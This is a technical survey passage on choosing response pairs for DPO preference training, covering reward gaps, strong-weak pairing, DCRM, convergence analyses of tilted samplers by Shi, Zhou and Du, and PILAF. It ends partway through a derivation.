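A wide reward gap between two responses makes a human label less informative. The label's variance falls from 0.25 at a gap of 0, where either response is equally likely to be chosen, to about 0.018 at a gap of 4. If the pairs are otherwise equally sensitive to the parameters, about 14 labels at a gap of 4 provide as much information as one at a gap of 0. A person who compares the best and worst of eight responses will often only confirm the scorer's ranking.

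Pairs with a gap in reward can be more informative than pairs with equal reward. If the reward depended on a single feature, two responses with equal reward would have the same feature value, and comparing them would give no information about the feature's weight. For a gap of $\Delta$, the information about that weight is proportional to $\sigma(\Delta)\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\Delta^2$. This is 0.20 at a gap of 1, peaks at 0.44 when the gap is about 2.4 and the better response wins 92% of the time, then falls to 0.28 at 4 and 0.09 at 6. With many features, responses with equal reward can still differ in their feature values, which makes comparing them informative, so closer pairs become more valuable.

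An automatic scorer that gives each response a fixed score always labels a given pair the same way. Its labels therefore have no random variation to learn from, and the main risk is that it picks the wrong winner. Suppose the true rewards of a model's responses have standard deviation 1 and the scorer adds an independent error with the same standard deviation to each. It then picks the wrong winner in 25% of random pairs, but in only about 4% of pairs made from the responses it scores highest and lowest out of eight.

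When people label the pairs, the choice of pairs should therefore depend on label variance, even if a scorer selects them. When a scorer labels the pairs, the choice should depend on the risk of a wrong ranking.

A wide gap in scores can partly reflect scoring errors. In the example, the scores of the selected pair differ by 4.0 on average but the true rewards by only 2.0, because selecting extreme scores also selects extreme errors. A bias that affects all responses, such as higher scores for longer answers, is worse. The best-scoring response will then tend to be long and the worst-scoring one short, and adding more candidates will strengthen this pattern.

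#### Experiments with narrow gaps

In experiments with automatic labels, wide quality gaps generally work better. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took response pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with responses rated by a language model, and divided them into three groups by the difference between the two ratings. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each group. The wider the gap, the higher the win rate on AlpacaEval and the faster the training loss fell.

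This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rating gap, because the preferred responses in the wide-gap pairs were probably also better. Ratings have a minimum, so a response can be far ahead of another only if its own rating is fairly high.

About half the pairs in UltraFeedback have a rating difference below 1, so discarding narrow pairs can remove much of the data. Pang and colleagues instead proposed MixDPO, which first applies DPO to the pairs with wider gaps and then trains the model to imitate the preferred responses in the remaining pairs. With a threshold of 0.5, about 7,400 pairs are used for imitation. For Llama-3-8B, this raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate from plain DPO's 9.4% to 14.4%, but lowered the Arena-Hard win rate from 20.4% to 16.6%. The claim that MixDPO consistently improves on DPO is therefore too strong.

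The result also depends heavily on the threshold. When Pang and colleagues raised it to 1.5, so that about half the pairs were used for imitation, the AlpacaEval win rate fell to 3.8%, almost exactly the model's starting rate. Imitation can be useful for some close pairs, but it does not replace DPO on the rest.

The best gap may also depend on the model being trained. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured whether a training step on each pair would point in the same direction as a step on a separate validation set. They divided 5,000 pairs into three groups by this measure and continued training on each. Training on the lowest-scoring group raised the loss on test pairs. Training on the highest-scoring group lowered the loss at first but then led to overfitting, while training on the middle group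 lowered it steadily.

The values depend on the model, so a pair that helps one model can harm another. Computing them took about ten hours for a model of 1 billion parameters, so Zhang and colleagues replaced them with two scores that take less computation, one of which is the gap in implicit reward. Training on the 50% to 64% of pairs selected with these scores raised the average win rate by 13.6% over training on all the pairs. The method selects from pairs that already have labels, so it reduces training but not labelling.

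These studies all rely on automatic labels. They support using pairs with wide or moderate quality gaps when a model ranks the responses, but they don't test whether people should label such pairs.

### Whether the winner or the contrast matters more

Widening the quality gap can mean improving the winner, worsening the loser, or both. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* tried to separate these effects by training Tülu-3-8B-SFT on responses that a reward model had sorted into five levels of quality. The table gives the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates after training on UltraFeedback prompts. The win rate before training was 12.7%.

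| Winner | Loser | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |

Raising the winner's quality from low to best adds 10.7 points to the win rate, while lowering the loser's from high to worst adds 2.9. On these prompts, the win rate rose at every step as the loser got worse, although the paper concludes that the loser's quality has no consistent effect. There was no clear trend on a second, smaller set of prompts.

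Improving the winner also widens the gap between it and the loser, so the researchers ran another experiment that controlled for this. With the gap held at about 3.5 points on the reward model's scale, better winners raised the win rate from 24.3% to 33.0%. With the gap at about 1.4, they raised it from 21.3% to 28.4%. The researchers then changed only the losers. Widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 raised the win rate by 1.4 percentage points, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 raised it by 0.8. In this setup, the quality of the winner clearly mattered more than the size of the gap.

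*What Matters in Data for DPO?* also explains why the loser can have so little effect. Early in training, when the policy gives each response about a 50% chance of winning, a DPO step moves the parameters in proportion to

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x).$$

If the winner comes from a fixed source and the loser is a random draw from the current model, the second term averages to zero because probabilities sum to one. This leaves only the first term, the step for imitating the winner. In an experiment with UltraFeedback prompts, DPO with such pairs reached an AlpacaEval win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for plain imitation of the same winners.

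If the loser is the worst of $N$ responses, the second term does not vanish, so training also moves probability away from poor answers. The benefit may be small. In a 2024 comparison by Khaki and colleagues, which the paper cites, pairing the best response with a random one worked about as well as pairing it with the worst.

#### When extra candidates help

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* analyses pairs made of the best of $K$ responses and one further random response. In its simplified model, a response is a number, and its reward falls with the squared distance from a target. The policy draws its responses from a normal distribution around its own guess. Let $\delta$ be the distance between guess and target, in standard deviations. Compared with random pairs, best-of-$K$ pairs multiply the curvature of the loss by

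$$\frac{\eta + 1}{2},$$

where $\eta$ is the average squared distance of the best response from the policy's guess, in the same units. More curvature generally makes optimisation easier.

When the guess is far from the target and $K$ is large enough for some response to land near the target, $\eta$ is about $\delta^2$. At $\delta = 3$, this makes the curvature about five times as high as with random pairs. With a realistic $K$, such as eight candidates, that ratio levels off at about 1.7 as the target gets farther away, and the model has to write nine responses instead of two. Extra candidates help most at the start of training, because once the guess is correct, the best response is usually close to it and the ratio falls to about one half.

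The calculation applies to the start of each round, when the policy predicts a 50% chance for every response. It does not take into account that a label on a pair with a wide true gap carries less information.

The paper also reports an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter language model. The researchers replaced the winners in UltraFeedback with the best of several responses from the starting model, as chosen by a reward model. The policy trained on these pairs won 52.7% of comparisons against one trained on the original pairs. A second round, with new winners from the improved policy, won 52.1% against the first round and 58.6% against the policy trained on the original pairs. The gains in each round are small, and the second round also involved more training.

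#### Why weak winners can still work

Strong-weak pairing works, which seems to conflict with the evidence that the winner matters most. Geng and colleagues trained the same Tülu model separately on responses from each of the 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5. The average benchmark score rose with the average rating gap between paired responses until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off. Better winners helped until their quality matched that of the Tülu model, and made little difference after that.

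The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. The gains from better winners in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* were largest on AlpacaEval, while Geng and colleagues averaged over 11 benchmarks. Some of the poor winners in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* may also have been worse than the model's own responses, and Geng and colleagues also found that improving such winners helped. Both studies found little benefit in widening the quality gap between winner and loser when it was already large.

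Training on the contrast between two responses can improve a model even when imitating the better one would harm it. Geng and colleagues removed the responses of strong models from UltraFeedback and trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the rest. Imitating the preferred responses lowered the model's average score from 57.8 to 54.0, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 59.0. The result that DPO can reduce to imitation doesn't apply here, because it requires the rejected responses to come from the current model.

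A positive quality gap did not always help. Training made the model worse when the preferred responses came from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter version. Geng and colleagues suspect that the rejected responses were so much better than the model's own that training it to avoid them suppressed good behaviour.

### Differences other than quality

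Two responses usually differ in many ways that have nothing to do with which is better. *DCRM* scores a pair by comparing its difference in quality with its total difference:

$$\mathrm{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(\Delta \hat r) - 0.5}{e + p + 1}.$$

$\Delta\hat r$ is the winner's reward-model score minus the loser's, $e$ is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other, and $p$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. A high value means that the winner is clearly better than the loser but otherwise similar to it.

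The researchers compared several ways of building pairs for the same 60,000 prompts. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates for two of the models they trained.

| Source of responses | Winner | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 12.6% | 14.2% |
| Starting model, best and worst of 5 | Higher reward | 22.4% | 22.8% |
| Gemma 2, best and worst of 5 | Higher reward | 15.9% | 24.6% |
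| Mistral, best and worst of 5 | Higher reward | 15.5% | 19.4% |
| One from Gemma 2, one from Mistral | Higher reward | 14.1% | 20.0% |
| One from Gemma 2, one from Mistral | Always Gemma 2 | 13.3% | 10.3% |

The last two rows use the same responses and differ only in the labels. The reward model scored the response from Gemma 2, the stronger model, higher in about 70% of pairs, so always labeling Gemma 2's response as preferred reversed the label on about 30% of pairs. For Llama-3.2-1B, this halved the win rate and left the model worse than before training. The trained models also learned traits that distinguished Gemma 2 from Mistral, such as using more emojis.

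Across a larger set of training runs, average DCRM correlated with improvement on AlpacaEval at 0.59, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone. Choosing the pair with the highest DCRM from a pool of existing responses also produced better models than choosing the pair with the widest reward gap. The correlation doesn't prove that similarity causes the gain, because pairs from the starting model have high DCRM and may also help by being close to what the model would write.

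#### The limits of strong-weak pairing

Always taking the winner from one model and the loser from another gives DPO a shortcut. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how easy it is to exploit. If the strong model shows some stylistic feature in a fraction $p_+$ of its responses and the weak model in a fraction $p_-$, a rule that looks only at this feature identifies the winner with probability

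$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_+ - p_-|.$$

In the earlier example with bullet points, this is 70%. More data doesn't weaken the shortcut, because every pair comes from the same two models. If many models supply responses and a judge picks the winner, a given style appears in both winning and losing responses, so it predicts the label less well unless better models also tend to share that style.

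Curci and colleagues took the prompts from the preference data for OLMo 2, an open model, and generated new responses with pairs of models from the same family. The original responses came from many models, and a judge rated them. Training on the original data raised a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, whereas training on the new datasets lowered it by an average of 0.1 points. Six other models also did worse when trained on responses from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B than on the original data, and about half of them scored lower than before training.

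The larger Qwen3 model wrote the longer response in 82% of these pairs, whereas the winner was the longer response in 55% of pairs in the original data. Some other pairs of models had no such difference in length but did no better. For two pairs of generators, Curci and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the winning responses to school mathematics problems from formatting alone, such as bold text and hash marks. It ranked a random winner above a random loser 83% of the time for one pair and 100% for the other.

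This shows that the shortcut exists, but not that it caused the poor results, because the original dataset also used different models and a judge. In a more direct test, Curci and colleagues drew responses from nine models in three tiers of ability and always labeled the response from the higher tier as preferred. Compared with the average single pair, this increased the gain for three of the four trained models, from 0.8 to 2.0 points in the best case. All four still did much worse than when trained on the original judged data.

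These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on responses from Qwen 2.5 models and matched the performance of the OLMo 2 data. They also found no gain from relabelling their best dataset with GPT-4o, which gave an average score of 62.9 instead of 63.4. The studies differed in their generators, the models they trained and their benchmarks, so it is unclear which difference matters most. Strong-weak pairing can clearly work, but a developer can't assume that it will work with any larger and smaller model from the same family.

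### What published recipes do

Geng and colleagues describe the 2024 Tülu 3 recipe, in which a pool of strong models answers 271,000 prompts, GPT-4o scores the responses, and the highest-scoring response is paired with a lower-scoring one. The scoring cost about $10,000. The OLMo 2 data was built in nearly the same way.

The developers used strong-weak pairing for the reasoning version of their next model. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the preference dataset, Dolci Think DPO, which is made of pairs with a clear difference in capability. Training the model to imitate some responses no longer improved it, so the developers paired those responses with worse ones to create a useful contrast. They argue that the value of a pair depends mainly on the difference between its responses and less on how good either one is.

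Curci and colleagues report that the Olmo 3 developers also found that pairs labelled by a judge and pairs labelled by model size provided complementary signals. The Olmo 3 recipe is evidence that strong-weak pairing is practical at scale, but it is not a fully independent test because Hamish Ivison worked on both Olmo 3 and the study by Geng and colleagues.

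## Mixtures that speed up convergence, by Shi, Zhou and Du

Because of the sigmoid in the DPO loss, pairs with a wide quality gap hardly move the parameters once the model confidently predicts the winner. Shi and colleagues calculated how much more often training must use such pairs to make up for this. Their analysis, released in September 2024 and revised in February 2025, measures efficiency in gradient steps rather than labels.

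### A finite list of responses

The analysis considers a single prompt with a finite list $\mathcal{Y}$ of possible responses. Each response has its own parameter $\theta_y$, and the policy is

$$\pi_\theta(y) = \frac{e^{\theta_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\theta_{y'}}}.$$

In their conference slides, Shi and colleagues call this a multi-armed bandit, the standard model of repeated choice among fixed options. Responses share no features, so the model cannot extrapolate from one to another. Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, all true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and training starts from the reference model. Each step uses the exact gradient, averaged over every pair the sampler could draw and over infinitely many labels for each pair.

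Progress is measurable as the error in the reward gap between two responses,

$$\delta(y_1,y_2) = \Delta r^* - \Delta r_\theta.$$

At the start, every implicit reward is zero, so no error exceeds 1. Small errors matter because the log-odds between two responses depend on the error divided by $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, an error of 0.07 makes the odds wrong by a factor of about two.

Shi and colleagues compare three samplers:

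- The uniform sampler draws both responses from the list with equal probabilities.
- The reward-guided sampler draws some pairs uniformly. In the others, which we can call tilted pairs, it draws one response with probability proportional to $e^{r^*(y)}$ and the other with probability proportional to $e^{-r^*(y)}$.
- The policy-guided sampler does the same with the implicit reward $r_\theta$ in place of $r^*$. The two probabilities in a tilted pair are then proportional to $(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})^{\beta}$ and $(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})^{-\beta}$.

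Suppose the list has three answers about the soft-boiled egg, with true rewards 0, 0.5 and 1. In a tilted pair, the reward-guided sampler draws the first response with probabilities of 19%, 31% and 51%, and the second with the same probabilities in reverse order. This sampler can't be used in practice because it requires the true rewards, but Shi and colleagues include it to prove the idea. The policy-guided sampler needs only the current model and the reference model, and its distribution changes at every step as the implicit rewards change.

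### Turning a difference of sigmoids into a difference of rewards

Let $e_y = r^*(y) - r_\theta(y)$ be the error in one response's implicit reward, so that $\delta(y,y') = e_y - e_{y'}$. If training gives the comparison of $y$ with $y'$ a weight $w(y,y')$, a step of size $\eta$ changes $\theta_y$ by

$$\eta\,\beta \sum_{y'} w(y,y')\,\big[\sigma(\Delta r^*) - \sigma(\Delta r_\theta)\big].$$

If the bracket contained the difference of rewards, $\delta(y,y')$, and all weights were 1, the sum would be $|\mathcal{Y}|\,(e_y - \bar e)$, where $\bar e$ is the average error over the list. With $\eta = 1/(\beta^2 |\mathcal{Y}|)$, the implicit reward of every response would change by exactly $e_y - \bar e$, apart from a constant that all responses share. A single step would therefore solve the problem by making all the errors equal and their differences zero.

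The real bracket contains a difference of sigmoids. Expanding it to first order around the true gap gives

$$\sigma(\Delta r^*) - \sigma(\Delta r_\theta) \approx \sigma'(\Delta r^*)\,\delta.$$

The factor $\sigma'$ is 0.25 for two equally good responses, 0.197 for a gap of 1 and 0.0066 for a gap of 5. It distorts the step because it shrinks the error by a different amount for each pair. Choosing $w = 1/\sigma'$ cancels it, and this weight has a convenient form. Since $\sigma'(z) = \sigma(z)\,\sigma(-z)$,

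$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(z)} = (1+e^{-z})(1+e^{z}) = 2 + e^{z} + e^{-z}.$$

Each term corresponds to a way of drawing pairs. The constant 2 gives every pair the same weight, which is uniform sampling. With $z = r^*(y_1) - r^*(y_2)$, the term $e^z$ factors into $e^{r^*(y_1)}$ and $e^{-r^*(y_2)}$, so it corresponds to drawing $y_1$ from the distribution tilted towards high reward and $y_2$, independently, from the distribution tilted towards low reward. The term $e^{-z}$ corresponds to the same draw with $y_1$ and $y_2$ swapped. A mixture of uniform and tilted pairs therefore gives the required weighting without computing a weight for every possible pair.

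The ratio of uniform to tilted pairs is $|\mathcal{Y}|^2$ to $\sum_{y,y'} e^{r^*(y)-r^*(y')}$. Tilted pairs make up 54% of the total in the egg example, and between 50% and 56% whenever all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Shi and colleagues also scale each step by the total weight, because drawing pairs from a probability distribution reproduces only the relative weights.

Within this range of rewards, the correction is small. A pair of equally good responses gets a weight of 4, and a pair whose rewards differ by 1 gets about 5.1, only 27% more. A difference of 5 would give a weight of about 150.

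The policy-guided sampler expands around the implicit gap instead, so the factor to cancel is $\sigma'(\Delta r_\theta)$, which can be computed from the two models. At the first step all implicit gaps are zero, so even the tilted pairs are drawn uniformly. As the implicit rewards approach the true ones, the sampler approaches the reward-guided one.

Drawing pairs uniformly and multiplying each pair's loss by $1/\sigma'$ gives the same expected step as changing the sampler and, near the solution, roughly the same total label noise. Speed therefore depends on the weights. Changing the sampler is one way to apply them, with the advantage that it avoids the occasional very large step that a huge weight on a single pair would cause.

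### Linear and quadratic convergence

After cancelling $\sigma'$, only the second-order term of the expansion remains. The second derivative of the sigmoid never exceeds 0.097 in size, and for gaps up to 1, $\sigma'$ is at least 0.196. With the reward-guided sampler, the largest error after a step is therefore at most

$$\frac{0.097}{0.196}\,\max \delta^2 < 0.5\, \max \delta^2.$$

One step reduces an error of 0.1 to below 0.005, and the next reduces it to below 0.0000125. This convergence is quadratic, as in Newton's method for solving equations. Once the error is small, the number of correct decimal places roughly doubles at each step, whereas with linear convergence it grows by a fixed amount.

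Shi and colleagues prove that after $T$ steps the largest error is at most $0.588^T$ for the uniform sampler and $0.611^{2^T-1}$ for the policy-guided one. The constant 0.611 is larger than 0.5 because an implicit gap can exceed the largest true gap. The error after the first step can be as large as 0.39, so an implicit gap can reach 1.39, where $\sigma'$ is only about 0.16. The table compares the bounds.

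| Steps | Uniform | Policy-guided | Reward-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5 | 0.07 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Shi and colleagues also prove a lower bound for the uniform sampler by constructing problems on which its error cannot shrink faster than linearly. They do this because an upper bound alone would not show that uniform sampling is slower, since a better proof might improve that bound.

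Suppose three responses have rewards 0, 0 and 1, and the errors in the estimated reward gaps are already small. Under uniform sampling, an error in the gap between the two bad answers shrinks about 18% faster than an error in the gap between the bad answers and the good one, because $\sigma'$ is larger for the equal pair. A step size that removes one error exactly therefore leaves part of the other. The best compromise reduces each error to about 8% of its previous size at every step, and this rate doesn't improve as training continues. If pairs are weighted by $1/\sigma'$, both errors shrink at the same rate, so one step size can remove both to first order.

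The same example shows that uniform sampling can converge much faster than its upper bound implies. If the error shrank to 8% of its previous value at every step from the start, it would be about $4 \times 10^{-6}$ after five steps instead of 0.07. The policy-guided sampler still reaches a smaller error eventually, but the difference after a few steps may be far smaller than the two bounds suggest.

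The uniform sampler gives every response on the list the same probability throughout training, whereas ordinary on-policy DPO draws pairs from the current model. The lower bound therefore does not apply to on-policy DPO. Kim and colleagues show that on-policy DPO can converge faster than linearly in the number of rounds if each batch is larger by a logarithmic factor. But each of their rounds takes many gradient steps, so the two convergence rates are in different units, and neither result shows that the policy-guided mixture beats on-policy sampling.

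### When rewards have a wider range

The assumption that rewards lie between 0 and 1 excludes any problem with a pair on which labellers agree more than 73% of the time, because 73% is the win rate at the largest possible reward gap, 1.

Repeating the calculation for the reward-guided sampler with rewards from 0 to 1.5 gives an error after the first step of at most about 97% of the starting error, and later steps shrink it faster. With rewards from 0 to 2, the bound allows the error to grow, so the five-step figures no longer apply. Training could still converge in that case, because smaller steps at first could bring the errors down to the point where quadratic convergence begins.

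The first-order expansion is unreliable when errors are large. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair for which a reward model scored the wrong answer 6.2 higher, while the language model's implicit reward favoured the correct answer by 5.5. If the reward model's scores are taken as the truth, the error $\delta$ is 11.7. The policy-guided weight for an implicit gap of 5.5 is about 247, and the difference of sigmoids is 0.99. Their product is about 245, which is about 21 times the error it is supposed to approximate. In this case the weighting would also push the model hard towards a wrong answer.

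Huang and colleagues use the size of the remaining gap to select pairs from existing preference data. Their score is

$$M_{AP} = |\Delta \hat r| - |\Delta r_\theta|,$$

where $\Delta\hat r$ is the reward model's gap. The absolute values protect against the disagreement in the example, for which the score is only 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3. In a preliminary test with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, training on the 40% of pairs with the highest scores worked better than training on equally many pairs selected by either gap alone or at random.

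When the reward gap is the same, this selection rule favours narrow implicit gaps, whereas the policy-guided sampler favours wide ones. They differ because Huang and colleagues look for pairs from which the model still has much to learn, while Shi and colleagues correct the weight of every pair so that the combined step points in the right direction. Shi and colleagues also assume that using a pair more often has no drawback.

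The mixture has a cost when humans provide the labels, because it makes each step more accurate by collecting many labels whose outcome is easy to predict. If the implicit rewards are accurate, the sampler uses a pair with a reward gap of 5 about 38 times as often as a pair of equally good responses, although in the finite-list setting each label on the pair with the gap carries only about one thirty-eighth as much information.

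### Noisy gradients

Real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of labels, which makes it noisy. For this case, Shi and colleagues prove a weaker result, in which the noise limits how small the error can become. They prove no lower bound for uniform sampling with noisy gradients, so their theory does not show that their samplers outperform it in this setting.

Suppose each step of the policy-guided sampler replaces the error with 0.611 times its square, plus at most 0.05 of noise. Starting from 1, the bound on the error falls to 0.66, 0.32, 0.11 and 0.058, and settles near 0.052. The fast phase ends after about four steps, and only more labels per step can reduce the error further.

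The exact-gradient figures require an enormous number of labels. Detecting an error of $2 \times 10^{-7}$ in the reward gap between two nearly equal responses means knowing their win rate to within about $5 \times 10^{-8}$, which takes about $10^{14}$ labels on that pair. Even detecting an error of 0.07, the uniform sampler's bound after five steps, takes about 800 labels on one pair. In a project that pays for labels, noise would limit accuracy long before the difference between linear and quadratic convergence mattered. The theory is more relevant to cheap automatic labellers, especially those that report a win probability instead of a single choice.

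### From a list of answers to a language model

A language model cannot draw usefully from all texts with equal probability, because nearly all of them are gibberish. Shi and colleagues therefore change the base distribution from uniform to the current model. The uniform pairs become ordinary on-policy pairs, and the two responses in a tilted pair come from

$$\pi^{+} \propto \pi_\theta^{3/2}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{-1/2}, \qquad \pi^{-} \propto \pi_\theta^{1/2}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1/2}.$$

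The distributions $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ are the current model's probabilities multiplied by $(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})^{1/2}$ and $(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})^{-1/2}$, respectively. The first exaggerates what training has changed so far, while the second undoes half of it.

Computing $\pi^+$ exactly would require a sum over all possible responses. Shi and colleagues approximate it by mixing logits, the scores that a model gives to each possible next token before converting them to probabilities. At every token, both models read the text so far, and the sampler combines their logits as

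$$\ell^{+} = \tfrac{3}{2}\,\ell_\theta - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell_{\text{ref}}, \qquad \ell^{-} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell_\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell_{\text{ref}}.$$

It converts the mixture to probabilities, draws a token, and repeats the process for the next one. Suppose the answer about the egg can begin with "Six" or "Cooking". The current model gives "Six" a probability of 60%, and the reference model gives it 20%. Before any adjustment for temperature, the $\pi^+$ response begins with "Six" 79% of the time and the $\pi^-$ response 38% of the time.

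The method generates only two responses per pair and needs no separate scorer, unlike choosing the best and worst of several responses. It needs extra compute because it runs two models at every token of a tilted response. Mixing token by token differs from tilting the probability of the whole response, because it renormalises at every token and so ignores how the two models would differ later in the text.

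The practical sampler departs from the theorem in two other ways. Its exponent is ½ instead of $\beta$. In terms of the implicit reward, the theoretical sampler multiplies probabilities by $e^{\pm r_\theta}$ and the practical one by $e^{\pm r_\theta/(2\beta)}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the practical sampler's exponent on $e$ is five times as large, so the weights no longer cancel $\sigma'$.

Changing the base distribution also removes the one-step solution. In the finite-list setting, drawing pairs from the current model multiplies the change in $\theta_y$ by $\pi_\theta(y)$. If a response has a probability of 0.1%, its $\theta_y$ changes a thousandth as much as it would with a probability close to 1 and the same errors. Its error remains long after the errors of common responses have disappeared. The weighting $1/\sigma'$ can still be useful with this base distribution because it approximately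 aligns the training gradient with the gradient of $J$, as Feng and colleagues show.

The share of tilted pairs in the experiments did not follow the theory either. Shi and colleagues used 70% in one setting and 100% in another, while their formula gives about 96% and 61%, respectively. They also report that tilted pairs alone gave no stable gain, which is hard to reconcile with the 100% setting. The exponent and the share are best seen as tuning choices inspired by the theory.

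### Results on language models

The experiments compare four samplers over three iterations of generating pairs, labelling them with a reward model and training. Vanilla sampling draws both responses from the reference model, on-policy sampling draws both from the current model, and hybrid sampling draws one from each, as in GSHF. The table gives win rates on test prompts after the third iteration, averaged over three random seeds.

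| Sampler | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| On-policy | 78.3% | 83.5% |
| Hybrid | 78.7% | 82.1% |
| Proposed mixture | 80.7% | 84.4% |

The proposed mixture has the highest win rate on both datasets, beating vanilla sampling by 7.4 points on Safe-RLHF and 5.4 on Iterative-Prompt. Most of that improvement comes from sampling from the current model, since on-policy sampling alone accounts for 5.0 and 4.5 of those points. The remaining 2.4 and 0.9 points might come from the tilted pairs.

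Three seeds are few for measuring differences of this size. With three runs per method, a conventional significance test requires a difference of about 2.3 times the standard deviation between runs. The gain on Safe-RLHF would be significant if that standard deviation were about 1 point or less, but the gain on Iterative-Prompt would be significant only if it were below 0.4. Hybrid sampling also beats on-policy sampling by 0.4 points on one dataset and trails it by 1.4 on the other, so a lead of about a point might not carry over to new prompts. The Safe-RLHF result is reasonable evidence for the mixture, while the Iterative-Prompt result also favors it but adds little support.

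The same reward model labels the training pairs and scores the final responses, so a sampler that helps the policy exploit that model's errors would also get a higher win rate. The tilted pairs might make such exploitation easier, since $\pi^+$ exaggerates whatever the reward model has already rewarded. Scoring the final responses with a second reward model or human raters could have tested for this.

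The experiments also don't measure the speed that the theorems describe. If training starts from the reference model, all four samplers draw from the same distribution in the first iteration, so the tilts matter only in the second and third. Within an iteration, the model takes many gradient steps on a fixed set of pairs, whereas in the theory the sampler changes at every step. A direct test would plot the true objective against the number of gradient steps, with the same number of labels per step for each sampler.

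## PILAF: matching the training gradient to the true objective

Shi, Zhou and Du chose their mixture so that training would reach the right rewards in few steps. Feng and colleagues arrived at nearly the same mixture by looking for pairs that make the average DPO step point in the direction that raises the true objective $J$ fastest. They released their method, PILAF (Policy-Interpolated Learning for Aligned Feedback), in February 2025 and published it at ICML that year.

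Ordinary DPO lacks this property. According to *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a weakness of DPO is that no theory links a fall in its loss to a rise in expected reward, while a strength is that the loss can use responses from any source. PILAF provides such a link but restricts where the responses can come from.

### The exact scheme

Feng and colleagues call the exact version of their method T-PILAF, where the T stands for "theoretical". It uses two tilted versions of the current model:

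$$\pi^{+}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, e^{r_\theta(x,y)}}{Z^{+}(x)}, \qquad \pi^{-}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, e^{-r_\theta(x,y)}}{Z^{-}(x)}.$$

The factors $Z^+$ and $Z^-$ make the probabilities sum to one. Since $r_\theta = \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the tilted models are proportional to $\pi_\theta^{1+\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}^{-\beta}$ and $\pi_\theta^{1-\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}$. The first goes a little further in the direction of training, and the second goes part of the way back to the reference model. The practical sampler of Shi, Zhou and Du has the same form with ½ in place of $\beta$, which makes a large difference when $\beta = 0.1$. In the earlier example, where the current model begins its answer with "Six" 60% of the time, that sampler's tilted models do so 79% and 38% of the time, compared with 64% and 56% for T-PILAF's.

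For each prompt, the sampler draws one response from each tilted model with probability

$$p_0(x) = \frac{Z^+(x)\,Z^-(x)}{1 + Z^+(x)\,Z^-(x)},$$

and otherwise draws both from $\pi_\theta$. The product $Z^+Z^-$ is the average of $e^{\Delta r_\theta}$ over independent pairs from the current model. It equals 1 if all implicit rewards are the same and is larger otherwise, so tilted pairs always make up at least half of the total. If the implicit rewards of the model's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, then $Z^+Z^- = e^{s^2}$. The share of tilted pairs is 56% for $s = 0.5$, 73% for $s = 1$ and 98% for $s = 2$.

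The scheme also multiplies the loss on each prompt by a weight

$$w(x) = \frac{1 + Z^+(x)\,Z^-(x)}{\bar Z},$$

where $\bar Z$ is the average of the numerator over prompts. A prompt with $s = 2$ therefore counts 28 times as much as one on which the model still matches the reference model.

### Why the gradients align

The proof combines the tilted pairs and the ordinary pairs into one density and then compares the two gradients. Substituting $p_0$ and the tilted models into the mixture gives

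$$\mu(y_1,y_2 \mid x) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)}{1+Z^+Z^-}\,\big(1 + e^{\Delta r_\theta}\big).$$

Feng and colleagues chose this value of $p_0$ because the product $Z^+Z^-$ in it cancels the two normalising factors in the tilted models.

The loss on a pair does not depend on which response comes first, so we can average $\mu$ with its mirror image. The bracket then becomes $\tfrac12(2 + e^{\Delta r_\theta} + e^{-\Delta r_\theta})$, which is $1/(2\sigma'(\Delta r_\theta))$ by the identity that Shi, Zhou and Du also use. Writing $\bar\mu$ for the averaged density and multiplying by the prompt weight gives

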